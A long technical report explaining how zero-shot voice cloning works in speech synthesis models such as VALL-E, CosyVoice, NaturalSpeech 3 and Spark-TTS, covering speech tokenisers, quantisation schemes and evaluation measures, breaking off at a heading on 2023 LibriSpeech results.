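# Autoregressive speech models and voice cloning from a few seconds of reference speech

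## What voice cloning from reference speech is

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. For most of its history, a TTS system could speak only in the voices of people whose recordings were used to build it. Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice. In zero-shot voice cloning, the model copies the voice of someone absent from its training data, using a short recording and no retraining. This recording is called the reference speech, and some researchers call it an "acoustic prompt" or an "enrolled recording". Since 2023, three seconds of reference speech have been enough to make a usable copy of a voice.

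Voice cloning from reference speech was proposed before the systems that made it work well. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2018) suggested that cloning could give people who have lost their voice a natural way to speak again, but warned that it would also let people impersonate others without consent.

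Voice cloning is hard because text specifies the words but leaves open the timbre (the lasting tone quality of a voice), the prosody (its rhythm, pitch movement and stress), and the effects of the room and microphone. A cloning model has to infer these from a few seconds of the speaker saying something else.

### The older pipeline

Before 2023, most TTS systems worked in three stages, which *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin et al., 2021) calls text analysis, acoustic model and vocoder. Text analysis spells out numbers and abbreviations ("1989" becomes "nineteen eighty nine") and then replaces letters with phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Phonemes are useful in English because the same letters can stand for different sounds, as "ough" does in "though" and "tough".

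The acoustic model turns the phonemes into a mel spectrogram, a grid in which each cell holds the strength of the sound in one frequency band (the row) at one moment (the column). The rows follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing and gives more detail to the low frequencies that matter most for understanding speech. The vocoder then converts the grid into a waveform, the list of air-pressure values that a loudspeaker plays back.

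Tacotron 2, a Google system, shows how well this could work for one voice. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, trained it on 24.6 hours of speech from a single professional speaker. Its spectrogram has 80 rows and a new column every 12.5 milliseconds, and its vocoder produces 24,000 audio samples per second. Listeners rated the result 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.58 for the speaker's own recordings. By the end of 2017, then, synthetic speech could sound nearly human, but only after a speaker had spent days recording in a studio. The open problem was how to add a new voice without repeating that work.

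### Two routes to a new voice

*Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, 2018) compared two ways to clone a voice from a few samples of speech. Both start from a model that can already produce speech in many voices. The model uses most of its parameters for all speakers, but it also has a separate speaker embedding for each one, which is a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises that speaker's voice.

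One shortcut is speaker adaptation, which means training the model a little further on transcribed recordings of the new person. The other is speaker encoding, in which a second network, the speaker encoder, computes an embedding directly from the recording and the main model stays unchanged. Adapting the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes per person and produced a separate set of about 25 million parameters for each. Encoding took a few seconds and produced 512 numbers per person.

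Neither method copied the voice closely. Listeners rated similarity from 1 to 4, giving 3.91 to two real recordings of the same person and 1.52 to recordings of two different people. With ten samples of the new voice, whole-model adaptation scored 3.16 and encoding 2.85. With one sample, they scored 2.59 and 2.48, slightly closer to the score for different people than to the score for the same person.

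Jia and colleagues improved the encoder by training it instead on speaker verification, which means automatically checking whether a voice belongs to the claimed person. This task needs no transcripts and tolerates noise, so they could use recordings of 18,000 people. For voices outside the model's training data, the speech sounded just as natural but less like the target speaker. On VCTK, a standard set of English recordings by about 110 speakers, naturalness was 4.07 out of 5 for voices in the training data and 4.20 for new ones, while similarity fell from 4.22 to 3.28.

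Part of the problem was the training data. Text does not determine a voice, so a model trained on few voices tends to memorise them, which is how Tan and colleagues explain poor results on new speakers. Jia and colleagues trained the speech-producing part of their system on VCTK's roughly one hundred speakers, then used it to imitate speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The imitations scored 1.82 out of 5 for similarity, about the same as the 1.83 scored by two different real people of the same gender.

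The embedding was also part of the problem. A few hundred numbers, averaged over a recording, capture gender and general pitch well enough, but Jia and colleagues concluded that finer traits such as a speaker's prosody were lost, and that such a small vector could make little use of longer reference speech. Their system also failed to reproduce the speaker's accent, and they had trained the encoder only on North American speech.

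*YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, December 2021) is the best example of how far the older methods got. It uses a speaker encoder, but unlike the pipeline above, it reads plain letters instead of phonemes and trains as one piece, with no mel spectrogram passing between the parts. For eleven VCTK speakers kept out of training, listeners rated the similarity of its speech to the real voice between 4.06 and 4.17 out of 5, depending on the version, compared with 4.19 for real recordings.

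Those good results came from eleven people who had recorded under the same conditions as the training speakers. Portuguese was a harder test, because the training data held only one Portuguese speaker, a man. There the best version scored 3.19, against 4.41 for real recordings. Casanova and colleagues then used the first route and trained the model further on individual speakers. With 20 seconds of speech from one Portuguese woman, similarity rose from 2.77 to 4.43. Naturalness fell from 3.59 to 3.48, against 4.62 for her real recordings, and they advised using more than 45 seconds of speech. Further training could thus improve the similarity, but it had to be repeated for every new voice and lowered quality somewhat when the recording was short.

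### Speech as a sequence to continue

In January 2023, researchers at Microsoft presented VALL-E, which cloned voices without a speaker embedding or retraining. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, treated speech the way a language model treats text. A neural codec, trained to compress and reconstruct audio, first turns the sound into speech tokens, which are whole numbers that each represent a short slice of it. The tokens from the reference speech begin a sequence, and the model continues it with tokens for the new sentence. A continuation that fits the opening is in the same voice, so the model needs no separate summary of the speaker.

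VALL-E differed from earlier systems as much in its training data as in its method. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems had trained on at most about 600 hours of speech. VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, read by about 7,000 people. The recordings were noisier than studio speech and had no transcripts, so a speech recogniser produced transcripts, which contained errors. Because both changed, comparing VALL-E with YourTTS cannot show how much the data and the method each contributed.

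VALL-E's way of continuing a sequence is autoregressive, which means that the model produces one token at a time and conditions each on all the earlier ones. Write $c$ for the whole sequence of $T$ new tokens, $c_t$ for the token at step $t$, $x$ for the text and $r$ for the reference speech. Then

$$p(c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_{t-1}, x, r)$$

The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end, with every probability also conditioned on the text and the reference speech. For example, if a sequence has two tokens, and the first has probability 0.6 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the sequence has probability 0.3. During training, the model adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. To generate speech, it computes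 a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end.

Tacotron 2 was already autoregressive, predicting its mel spectrogram one column at a time. But it predicted continuous values, and its training penalised the squared distance from the true ones. If people say a certain word sometimes on a high pitch and sometimes on a low one, the prediction that minimises this penalty is the average, a pitch that perhaps nobody uses. Shen and colleagues did find that Tacotron 2's predicted spectrograms were smoother and less detailed than real ones. A model that predicts tokens can assign a probability to each version and then sample one. This is also why VALL-E produces two different readings when given the same text and reference speech twice.

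### Four measures

Researchers judge clones by much the same four numbers, two from machines and two from listeners.

Word error rate (WER) measures clarity. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the evaluator counts the words the recogniser got wrong, left out or added, then divides the total by the number of words in the intended text. A lower WER is better. When Wang and colleagues tested YourTTS on LibriSpeech, its WER was 7.7%. Real recordings had a WER of 2.2% rather than zero because the recogniser itself makes mistakes.

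Speaker similarity (SIM) estimates how alike two voices are. A speaker-verification model turns each recording into an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which ranges from -1 to 1. In the same test, YourTTS scored 0.337, and pairs of real recordings of the same person averaged 0.754. A score of 1 is therefore not a realistic target, and a SIM is hard to interpret without the score for real speech.

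A speaker-similarity score also means little unless the verification model is named. Casanova and colleagues evaluated their own system, YourTTS, on VCTK and measured 0.84 to 0.86 for its clones and 0.82 for real recordings, so the clones scored higher than real speech. Wang and colleagues used a stronger verification model and three seconds of reference speech. On VCTK speakers outside YourTTS's training data, they measured 0.33 for YourTTS and 0.53 for real speech.

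Similarity scores also depend on which version of the reference speech the clone is compared with. Some evaluators use the original, and others use a version that the codec has compressed and rebuilt, which tends to give a higher score because it shares the codec's distortions. *Natural Speech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for its system of 0.67 against the original and 0.76 against the rebuilt version.

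For the similarity mean opinion score (SMOS), listeners rate how close a clip sounds to the target speaker, from 1 to 5. The score is the mean of their ratings. YourTTS scored 3.45 on LibriSpeech, where real recordings scored 4.5.

The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) measures relative naturalness. Listeners hear two clips and rate how much better or worse one sounds than the other, from -3 to 3, with 0 for no difference. Shen and colleagues used this scale to compare Tacotron 2 with recordings of its speaker and got -0.27, a small but statistically reliable preference for the real voice. Researchers often fix their own system at zero instead, so a positive CMOS for real recordings means listeners preferred the recordings.

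### Four systems and how they differ

From here on, this report mostly discusses four systems. They all turn speech into tokens, but they differ in how autoregressive they are.

VALL-E is only partly autoregressive. Its codec represents each slice of sound with eight layers of tokens, from coarse to fine. An autoregressive model generates the first layer step by step, and a second model generates each of the other seven in a single pass over the whole sentence.

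NaturalSpeech 3, also from Microsoft, is useful here mainly as a contrast because its main form is non-autoregressive. It starts with every token hidden and fills them in over a few rounds. Ju and colleagues also built an autoregressive variant as a side experiment, to show that their codec would improve VALL-E too. They say non-autoregressive models are faster and make fewer errors, while autoregressive models have more varied and expressive prosody.

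In Alibaba's CosyVoice (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an autoregressive language model generates speech tokens, a flow-matching stage turns them into a mel spectrogram, and an ordinary vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform. Flow matching trains a network to transform random noise into a sample along a smooth path. CosyVoice still uses two pieces of the older technology, the mel spectrogram and a speaker embedding.

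*Spark-TTS* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) omits the flow-matching stage. It adapts a small text language model to generate speech tokens, which its codec's decoder converts directly into audio.

| System | Date | Maker | Autoregressive part | Hours of training speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Microsoft | First of eight token layers | 60,000 |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | March 2024 | Microsoft and several universities | None in the main form | 60,000; 200,000 in a larger run |
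| CosyVoice | July 2024 | Alibaba | Speech tokens, before flow matching | About 172,000, mostly Chinese |
| Spark-TTS | March 2025 | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Mobvoi and others | All generated speech tokens | About 100,000 |

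## How speech is turned into tokens

Digital audio is already a sequence of whole numbers, so a language model could in principle predict it directly, but the sequence is very long. A recording at 24 kHz, a common rate for speech synthesis, contains 24,000 samples per second, so ten seconds of speech is 240,000 samples. The same words as text would be a few dozen tokens. Each sample is also usually a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. WaveNet, the basis of Tacotron 2's vocoder, reduced these to 256. Wang and colleagues point out in the VALL-E paper that this made the vocabulary smaller but left the sequence just as long, so generation stayed slow.

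A tokeniser therefore also has to shorten the sequence, which means discarding most of the signal. In voice cloning, a language model can copy a voice from reference speech only if the tokens still encode that voice. Otherwise, another part of the system has to supply it.

### EnCodec: the voice in every frame

VALL-E's tokeniser is EnCodec, a neural codec that Meta designed to compress speech and music (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, 2022). Its encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the waveform. Four of its layers shorten the sequence by factors of 2, 4, 5 and 8, or 320 in total, so 24,000 samples per second become 75 vectors, or frames, per second, one about every 13 milliseconds. Each vector holds 128 numbers, according to *EnCodecMAE* (2023), a later paper that reuses the codec.

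The next step, vector quantisation, turns each frame into a token. The codec has a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training. The codec finds the entry nearest to the frame, and that entry's position in the list is the token. EnCodec's codebooks have 1,024 ($2^{10}$) entries, so each token takes 10 bits.

One codebook of this size describes a frame only roughly, and a much larger one is impractical. *SoundStream* (2021), the earlier codec from which EnCodec took its quantiser, illustrates the problem with a target of 6,000 bits per second. At 75 frames per second, that allows 80 bits per frame. A single codebook that used all 80 bits would need $2^{80}$ entries, about a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

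Residual vector quantisation uses several small codebooks instead, each of which encodes what the previous ones left over. Write $z$ for the frame and $e^{(i)}_k$ for entry $k$ of codebook $i$. Starting from $r_1 = z$, the codec computes

$$k_i = \arg\min_k \lVert r_i - e^{(i)}_k \rVert, \qquad r_{i+1} = r_i - e^{(i)}_{k_i}$$

The first formula picks the entry nearest to the current remainder $r_i$, and the second subtracts it to get the next remainder. The decoder adds the chosen entries back together. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the frame is 7.4 and the codebooks are {0, 5, 10}, {-2, 0, 2} and {-0.5, 0, 0.5}. The nearest entry in the first codebook is 5, which leaves 2.4. The second codebook contributes 2, which leaves 0.4, and the third contributes 0.5. The sum is 7.5, an error of 0.1. With three entries each, the three codebooks allow 27 combinations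 while storing only nine numbers.

VALL-E represents each second of speech as 75 frames, each with one token from each of eight codebooks. Each token is 10 bits, which gives $75 \times 8 \times 10 = 6{,}000$ bits per second, compared with 384,000 for the original 16-bit audio. Ten seconds of speech becomes a grid of 750 frames by 8 codebooks. The three seconds of reference speech that VALL-E needs become 225 frames, or 1,800 tokens. These take up about 2.25 kilobytes, compared with 144 kilobytes for the uncompressed recording.

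Défossez and colleagues trained the encoder, codebooks and decoder together. The training penalises differences between the original and rebuilt audio, both in the waveform and in mel spectrograms. It also uses discriminators, networks that learn to tell real audio from rebuilt audio, and pushes the codec towards output that they cannot distinguish from real audio. Picking the nearest codebook entry is an abrupt step, so it gives the encoder no useful signal about which way to adjust. The standard remedy, straight-through estimation, calculates the encoder's adjustment as if the quantiser had passed the frame on unchanged. The number of codebooks varies at random during training so that one model can work at bitrates from 1,500 to 24,000 bits per second.

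Because the codec is trained to reproduce the sound, each frame's tokens mix information about the phoneme with some information about the speaker, the room and the microphone. Researchers call these acoustic tokens. Wang and colleagues chose them because they preserve the speaker's identity. Tokens from HuBERT, a model that learns from untranscribed speech, can be turned back into intelligible speech but lose that identity.

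They add that EnCodec's first codebooks recover properties such as speaker identity, while the later ones hold fine detail. Measurements in the Spark-TTS paper by Wang and colleagues suggest that the division is less clear. They compared LibriSpeech recordings with codec reconstructions of them, where a perfect codec would score a speaker similarity of 1. EnCodec scored 0.89 with eight codebooks and 0.60 with two. The first two codebooks seem to hold only part of the voice, although some of the drop may come from the effect of general distortion on the verification model.

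### CosyVoice: tokens from a speech recogniser

Acoustic tokens are hard for the language model to predict, because much of what they encode has little to do with the text. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li et al., 2026), Alibaba's retrospective on its speech models, gives this as the reason the first CosyVoice used a different kind of token.

In the CosyVoice paper, Du and colleagues start with a speech recogniser and place a quantiser in the middle of it. The first six layers of the recogniser's encoder turn a mel spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. For the vector $h_l$ at frame $l$, the quantiser searches a single codebook of 4,096 entries $c_n$ for the nearest one:

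$$\mu_l = \arg\min_n \lVert h_l - c_n \rVert_2$$

The result $\mu_l$ is the speech token. The remaining layers receive the codebook entry in place of $h_l$ and are trained on transcribed recordings to transcribe the speech from it. This training favours tokens that preserve the information needed for a transcript, but does not reward preserving the voice. After training, only the first six layers and the quantiser are needed to produce tokens.

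Semantic tokens mainly carry what someone says, and little of who says it. CosyVoice's semantic tokens are called "supervised" because its tokeniser is trained on transcripts. Unlike EnCodec, this tokeniser has no matching decoder to turn tokens back into sound, so CosyVoice uses a flow-matching stage and a vocoder for that.

If the tokens preserve the words, the recogniser should work almost as well with the quantiser as without it. Du and colleagues trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech and found that adding the quantiser raised its word error rate only slightly on clean audiobook speech, from 2.89% to 3.18%. On the harder half of the LibriSpeech test data, the rate rose from 6.57% to 7.56%.

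The loss was larger for Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. There the quantiser raised the English error rate of Alibaba's multilingual recogniser from 9.79% to 15.43%, and its Chinese character error rate from 8.76% to 12.24%. The tokens still kept most of the words, and the Chinese result was slightly better than that of Whisper Large V3, OpenAI's recogniser, which had no such quantiser.

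### Finite scalar quantisation

Part of the loss came from leaving most of the codebook unused. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *CosyVoice 2* that a quantiser of this type used only 963 of its 4,096 entries, or 23%. Learned codebooks often have this problem because an entry that is rarely the nearest one gets few updates, so it stays far from the data and remains unused.

CosyVoice 2 replaces the learned codebook with finite scalar quantisation, which *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) introduced for images. The method projects each vector to a few numbers, typically fewer than ten, and rounds each number to one of a few fixed levels. The codebook is the set of all possible combinations of these levels, so it has no learned entries that could fall out of use during training.

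*ToneUnit* (2024), a paper on speech tokens for tonal languages, gives a small case with three numbers and three levels, -1, 0 and 1, which makes $3^3 = 27$ codes. Suppose the projected vector is (-1.2, 0.3, 0.9). The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from -1 to 1, giving about (-0.83, 0.29, 0.72), and rounding gives (-1, 0, 1). To get a single token, CosyVoice 2 reads the rounded values as the digits of a number. With $D$ values $\bar h_j$, each between $-K$ and $K$, and a shift by $K$ so that the digits start at zero, the token is

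$$\mu = \sum_{j=0}^{D-1} (\bar h_j + K)(2K+1)^j$$

In the example, $K = 1$, so the digits are 0, 1 and 2, and the token is $0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 9 = 21$.

CosyVoice 2 has 6,561 codes, as many as eight values with three levels each would give, and it used all of them. On Common Voice, the recogniser's English error rate was 10.67% with the new quantiser and 18.26% with the old one. When Du and colleagues changed only the quantiser in their TTS system, the word error rate of its English output fell from 3.81% to 2.57%, while speaker similarity barely changed, from 0.740 to 0.736.

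Finite scalar quantisation has not displaced residual quantisation, which most neural codecs still use, according to *Narrowband Voice Communication Using Streaming Neural Compression* (2026). When several finite scalar quantisers are stacked as in EnCodec, the remainders get smaller at every stage, and the later stages may leave many of their codes unused unless the remainders are rescaled.

CosyVoice 2 produces 25 tokens per second. Chen and colleagues estimate the capacity of such a stream as

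$$B_{\max} = r \log_2 K$$

where $r$ is the number of tokens per second and $K$ is now the number of codes. This gives about 317 bits per second, roughly a nineteenth of EnCodec's 6,000 in VALL-E. It is an upper limit, which the stream would reach only if all codes were equally common and independent of one another.

Very little of this capacity appears to encode the speaker's identity. Du and colleagues plotted 100 speech samples from each of three people. The three groups were visibly different before quantisation and nearly coincided afterwards. They also tried to train a classifier to identify speakers, which learned from the vectors before quantisation but not from the quantised ones. This does not prove, as they claim, that the tokeniser removes speaker information, because a different classifier might succeed.

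There are also signs that the tokens retain some information about the speaker. CosyVoice 2's language model uses the tokens of the reference speech to imitate accent, prosody and emotion, so they must carry some of the person's manner of speaking. In a later Alibaba experiment reported by Chen and colleagues, enlarging the codebook from 6,561 to 19,683 codes at 12.5 tokens per second raised speaker similarity in English from 0.616 to 0.776. Such a large gain suggests that the tokens affect the voice. Most of the timbre still has to come from elsewhere, and CosyVoice 2 gives its flow-matching stage both a speaker embedding and the mel spectrogram of the reference speech.

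### BiCodec: separate tokens for the voice

Spark-TTS has no flow-matching stage to add the speaker's voice later, so its tokens must encode it. Its codec, BiCodec, produces semantic tokens at a steady rate and a fixed set of 32 "global" tokens for the whole recording. The global tokens describe what stays constant, especially the speaker's timbre.

The semantic tokens come from wav2vec 2.0, a model pre-trained on large amounts of speech. BiCodec averages the output of three of the model's middle layers, chosen because they correlate with words and phonemes, and passes the result through another encoder. It then picks the nearest of the 8,192 entries in a codebook. Each semantic token takes 13 bits, and there are 50 per second, which makes 650 bits per second.

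For the global tokens, a second encoder, based on a design from speaker verification, takes the mel spectrogram as input. Its output grows with the length of the recording, so BiCodec uses 32 learned queries to reduce it to always 32 vectors. Each vector is a weighted average of the entire output, with more weight on the moments that better match its query. The Spark-TTS team used finite scalar quantisation for these vectors because they feared that a learned codebook would collapse in training.

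According to the paper's appendix, each vector becomes six numbers, each with four possible values. This gives $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible codes, or 12 bits per token. The 32 tokens together take $32 \times 12 = 384$ bits, or 48 bytes.

The usual figure of 650 bits per second for BiCodec excludes the 384 bits of global tokens. A three-second recording takes 1,950 bits for the semantic tokens and 2,334 bits in total, or about 292 bytes, compared with 2,250 bytes for EnCodec in VALL-E. Over ten seconds, the global tokens are a smaller share of the total, and the average rate is about 688 bits per second.

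To rebuild the audio, the decoder combines the semantic tokens with a single vector pooled from the global ones. Using more global tokens preserves the voice better. On LibriSpeech, similarity between the recordings and their reconstructions was 0.74 with 8 global tokens, 0.77 with 16 and 0.80 with 32. It was 0.83 when the global vectors were not rounded, so converting them to 32 tokens lowers similarity by only about 0.03.

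The separation is incomplete, however. Spark-TTS acknowledges that nothing in the training forces the semantic tokens to exclude information about the voice, and its cloning results suggest that they retain some. The English clones scored 0.474 for similarity when the language model received only the global tokens, and 0.584 when it also received the transcript and semantic tokens of the reference speech. NaturalSpeech 3's codec, FACodec, is designed for a finer separation.

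### How much voice survives at each bitrate

The Spark-TTS team compared BiCodec with other codecs on the same LibriSpeech recordings. The selection below includes DAC, a general audio codec that also uses residual quantisation, and X-codec2, a speech codec with a single finite scalar quantiser of 65,536 codes. The quality column shows scores from UTMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate a clip.

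| Codec | Tokens per second | Bits per second | Speaker similarity | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 12 codebooks | 600 | 6,000 | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| EnCodec, 8 codebooks | 600 | 6,000 | 0.89 | 3.07 |
| EnCodec, 2 codebooks | 150 | 1,500 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| DAC, 2 codebooks | 100 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| X-codec2 | 50 | 800 | 0.82 | 4.13 |
| BiCodec | 50, plus 32 global | 650, plus 384 bits | 0.80 | 4.18 |
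| BiCodec at half rate | 25, plus 32 global | 325, plus 384 bits | 0.71 | 4.13 |

Residual codecs lose quality quickly as codebooks are removed. BiCodec uses less than half the bitrate of EnCodec at 1,500 bits per second, yet preserves the voice much better. A plausible reason is that BiCodec encodes the speaker's voice once, in global tokens, while EnCodec encodes it again in every frame. But X-codec2 does about as well without global tokens, so encoding the voice separately cannot be the only way to get this result.

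EnCodec was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for all kinds of audio, whereas BiCodec handles only speech and got about a third of its 3,000 training hours from LibriSpeech, the source of the test recordings. Training on LibriSpeech cannot fully explain BiCodec's performance, though. BiCodec came slightly behind X-codec2 on LibriSpeech but ahead on other material, scoring 0.78 against 0.73 on Chinese phone recordings and 0.82 against 0.69 on expressive studio speech.

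Speech with higher predicted quality can be less similar to the original voice. BiCodec's output, for example, has higher predicted quality than EnCodec's at 6,000 bits per second but is less similar to the original speaker. A decoder with few bits to work from can fill in missing detail with clean, natural speech that doesn't quite match the speaker's voice.

### Continuous vectors instead of tokens

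Some developers think it is better not to round at all. *SemaVoice* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that discrete tokens put a "hard ceiling" on how faithfully a system can rebuild speech, because the detail lost in rounding cannot be recovered. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (VoxCPM team, 2026) raises the same concern and also objects to systems like CosyVoice, which restore the detail in a separate stage. The language model and the later stage are trained separately, so they cannot adapt to each other, and the system's overall quality depends on the tokeniser between them.

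VoxCPM2 is still autoregressive, but each step produces continuous values. Its encoder turns each second of speech into 25 vectors of 64 numbers, and the model groups these vectors in fours, so it takes only 6.25 steps per second of speech. A small flow-matching network, guided by the language model's output, samples the next group of vectors, because a model cannot assign a probability to every possible vector as it can to each of 1,024 tokens. Sampling also avoids the averaging seen in Tacotron 2.

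The VoxCPM team compared the speaker similarity of VoxCPM2's clones with that of up to four other systems in each of 24 languages. They report that VoxCPM2 scored best in 22, but their own figures show 21, because Qwen3-TTS scored higher in Italian. They credit much of this lead to the continuous vectors. The comparison cannot establish that, since VoxCPM2 also trained on more than two million hours of speech and the systems differ in many other ways.

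Continuous vectors bring back the problem that led CosyVoice to semantic tokens. SemaVoice explains that an encoder trained only to reconstruct sound produces vectors with a weak connection to the text. The language model then concentrates on acoustic texture at the expense of the whole sentence, and its errors build up from step to step. SemaVoice therefore trains its encoder to match WavLM, a pre-trained speech model whose internal features reflect what someone is saying. One penalty applies when the SemaVoice and WavLM vectors for the same moment point in different directions. Another applies when two moments are similar in WavLM's features but not as close in SemaVoice's. The encoder produces 15 vectors per second, and the finished system reached a word error rate of 1.71% in English.

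VoxCPM2 deals with the same problem by keeping some rounding inside the model, so it has no separate tokeniser. Finite scalar quantisation reduces the language model's internal state to 512 numbers, each rounded to one of nine levels. These numbers give a stable outline of the words and prosody, and another network adds back the acoustic detail.

Dang, Rao and colleagues (2026) use continuous vectors less for fidelity than to address the mismatch in length between speech and text, which they blame for slow generation and for skipped or invented words. Their system, TADA, from the company Hume AI, produces exactly one continuous vector for each text token, along with its duration. They calculate that a model with room for 2,048 tokens can hold 73 seconds of speech if it alternates text with 25 speech tokens per second, and 682 seconds if each text token has one speech vector attached.

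Alibaba has kept discrete tokens but narrowed their role. In its 2026 system Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the language model still predicts them, at 12.5 per second, because they keep the sequence short and let developers score and correct the model's output without generating audio. But the flow-matching stage now works from the language model's hidden states, the continuous vectors from which the model computes its token probabilities, instead of the tokens. Chen and colleagues explain that the hidden states carry information that the tokens leave out, and that errors in the finished sound can now help train the language model as well.

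## How VALL-E continues a voice

VALL-E's tokens encode the speaker's voice, so predicting them well is enough to clone it. Newer systems produce better speech, but VALL-E is still the standard example of the method. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) build the text-to-speech chapter of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, around it.

For each new sentence, VALL-E generates 75 frames per second of EnCodec codes, with one code from each of eight codebooks in every frame. The autoregressive model generates the codes for the first codebook, and the non-autoregressive model then runs seven times, once for each of the others. Both are transformers, networks that use attention to let each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. Each has 12 layers and represents every position as a vector of 1,024 numbers.

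### Two models for one grid

Write $c_{t,j}$ for the new token at frame $t$ from codebook $j$, and $c_{:,j}$ for that codebook's tokens at all $T$ frames. The reference speech has a grid of its own, $r$, and $x$ is the text as phonemes. The autoregressive model computes

$$p(c_{:,1} \mid x, r_{:,1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_{t,1} \mid c_{1,1}, \dots, c_{t-1,1}, x, r_{:,1})$$

This is the usual autoregressive product, applied to the first codebook alone. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of one penalty per token. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of 0.25, the penalty is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. At a probability of 0.5, it falls to 0.69.

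The non-autoregressive model covers the other seven codebooks:

$$p(c_{:,2}, \dots, c_{:,8} \mid c_{:,1}, x, r) = \prod_{j=2}^{8} p(c_{:,j} \mid c_{:,1}, \dots, c_{:,j-1}, x, r)$$

Here the product runs over codebooks instead of frames, and each of its seven factors gives the probability of one codebook's codes for the whole sentence. To generate codebook 5, for example, the model receives the phonemes, all eight codebooks of the reference speech, and codebooks 1 to 4 of the new speech. Multiplying the two formulas gives the probability of the complete grid.

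VALL-E splits the work this way partly because the length of the output is hard to predict. People speak at very different speeds, so Wang and colleagues thought it would be hard to train a network to predict how many frames a sentence needs in a given voice. An autoregressive model doesn't need this prediction, because it continues until it draws the end marker. The length is then fixed, and the non-autoregressive model can fill each remaining codebook in one pass. Ten seconds of speech takes about 750 steps and seven passes, whereas generating every token in turn would take 6,000 steps.

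When the model fills a codebook in one pass, it chooses the token for each frame without access to its choices for the neighbouring frames. If a word could plausibly be high or low in pitch, some frames might come out high and others low. This would do most harm in the first codebook, where the timing and pitch are not yet decided. The later codebooks mostly refine a sound that the earlier ones have already determined.

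### Training on ordinary recordings

The autoregressive model needs no special training to clone a voice. Wang and colleagues cut random 10- to 20-second stretches from audiobook recordings and trained the model to predict each token from the phonemes and the tokens before it. They did not label any part of a stretch as reference speech or put a marker between a reference and its continuation.

A 15-second stretch of training speech has 1,125 tokens in the first codebook. After the first 225, the model predicts each of the other 900 from at least three seconds of the same reader's speech, so it is trained to continue a voice. Because the reader rarely changes in the middle of a stretch, tokens that match the earlier voice are more likely to come next, and the model learns to give them a higher probability. Cloning is the same task with opening tokens from a speaker who wasn't in the training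 data.

The non-autoregressive model does train with an explicit reference. At each training step, Wang and colleagues picked one of codebooks 2 to 8 at random as the target. They gave the model the true tokens of the lower codebooks, along with a random three-second segment of the same recording in all eight codebooks. For each frame, the model adds the vectors of the available tokens, so a reference frame is the sum of eight vectors and a new frame is the sum of fewer.

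This separate reference helps the model match the speaker's voice. In *VALL-E 2*, the paper on VALL-E's successor, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) also trained a non-autoregressive model without it, then supplied the reference speech as the beginning of the target sequence. Speaker similarity on LibriSpeech fell from 0.639 to 0.530. They explain that a model trained with a separate reference can extract more about the speaker because it can use all eight codebooks.

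### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a woman says "My sister lives above the bakery on the corner" in exactly three seconds, and VALL-E has to generate "The train leaves at noon" in her voice.

1. The system converts both sentences to phonemes, 31 for the first and 15 for the second, and joins them into a single text of 46 phonemes.
2. EnCodec turns the recording into 225 frames of eight tokens. The autoregressive model receives only the 225 tokens from the first codebook.
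3. These tokens already account for the first 31 phonemes, so the most probable continuation is the sound of the other 15. The model draws a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Say it draws the end marker after 120 tokens, which is 1.6 seconds of speech.
4. The non-autoregressive model runs seven times. Each time it takes in the 46 phonemes, the 225 reference frames and the 120 new frames, and picks the most probable token for each new frame. That adds $7 \times 120 = 840$ tokens.
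5. EnCodec's decoder turns the $8 \times 120 = 960$ new tokens into 38,400 audio samples.

This procedure requires a transcript of the reference speech. Without it, the text would contain only the 15 new phonemes, and the 225 opening tokens would match none of them.

Random drawing is also essential in step 3. Wang and colleagues found that beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sequence, could send the autoregressive model into an endless loop. According to Chen and colleagues, always taking the most probable token produces continual silence. Randomness also varies the delivery. VALL-E stressed "must" in only one of two runs on "I must do something about it".

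Some developers still use this arrangement. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* describes a "continuation cloning" mode that joins the reference transcript to the target text and puts the reference audio first, as VALL-E does. It also describes a mode that needs no transcript. The VoxCPM team expect continuation to give the closer copy because they train the other mode on pairs of separate clips, which can differ in fine acoustic detail even when the speaker is the same.

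*Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a system that offers both modes. Continuation gave higher speaker similarity in all 11 languages of a multilingual test. On a separate English test, it raised similarity from 0.700 to 0.715 but also raised the word error rate from 1.49% to 1.68%.

### The 2023 results on LibriSpeech

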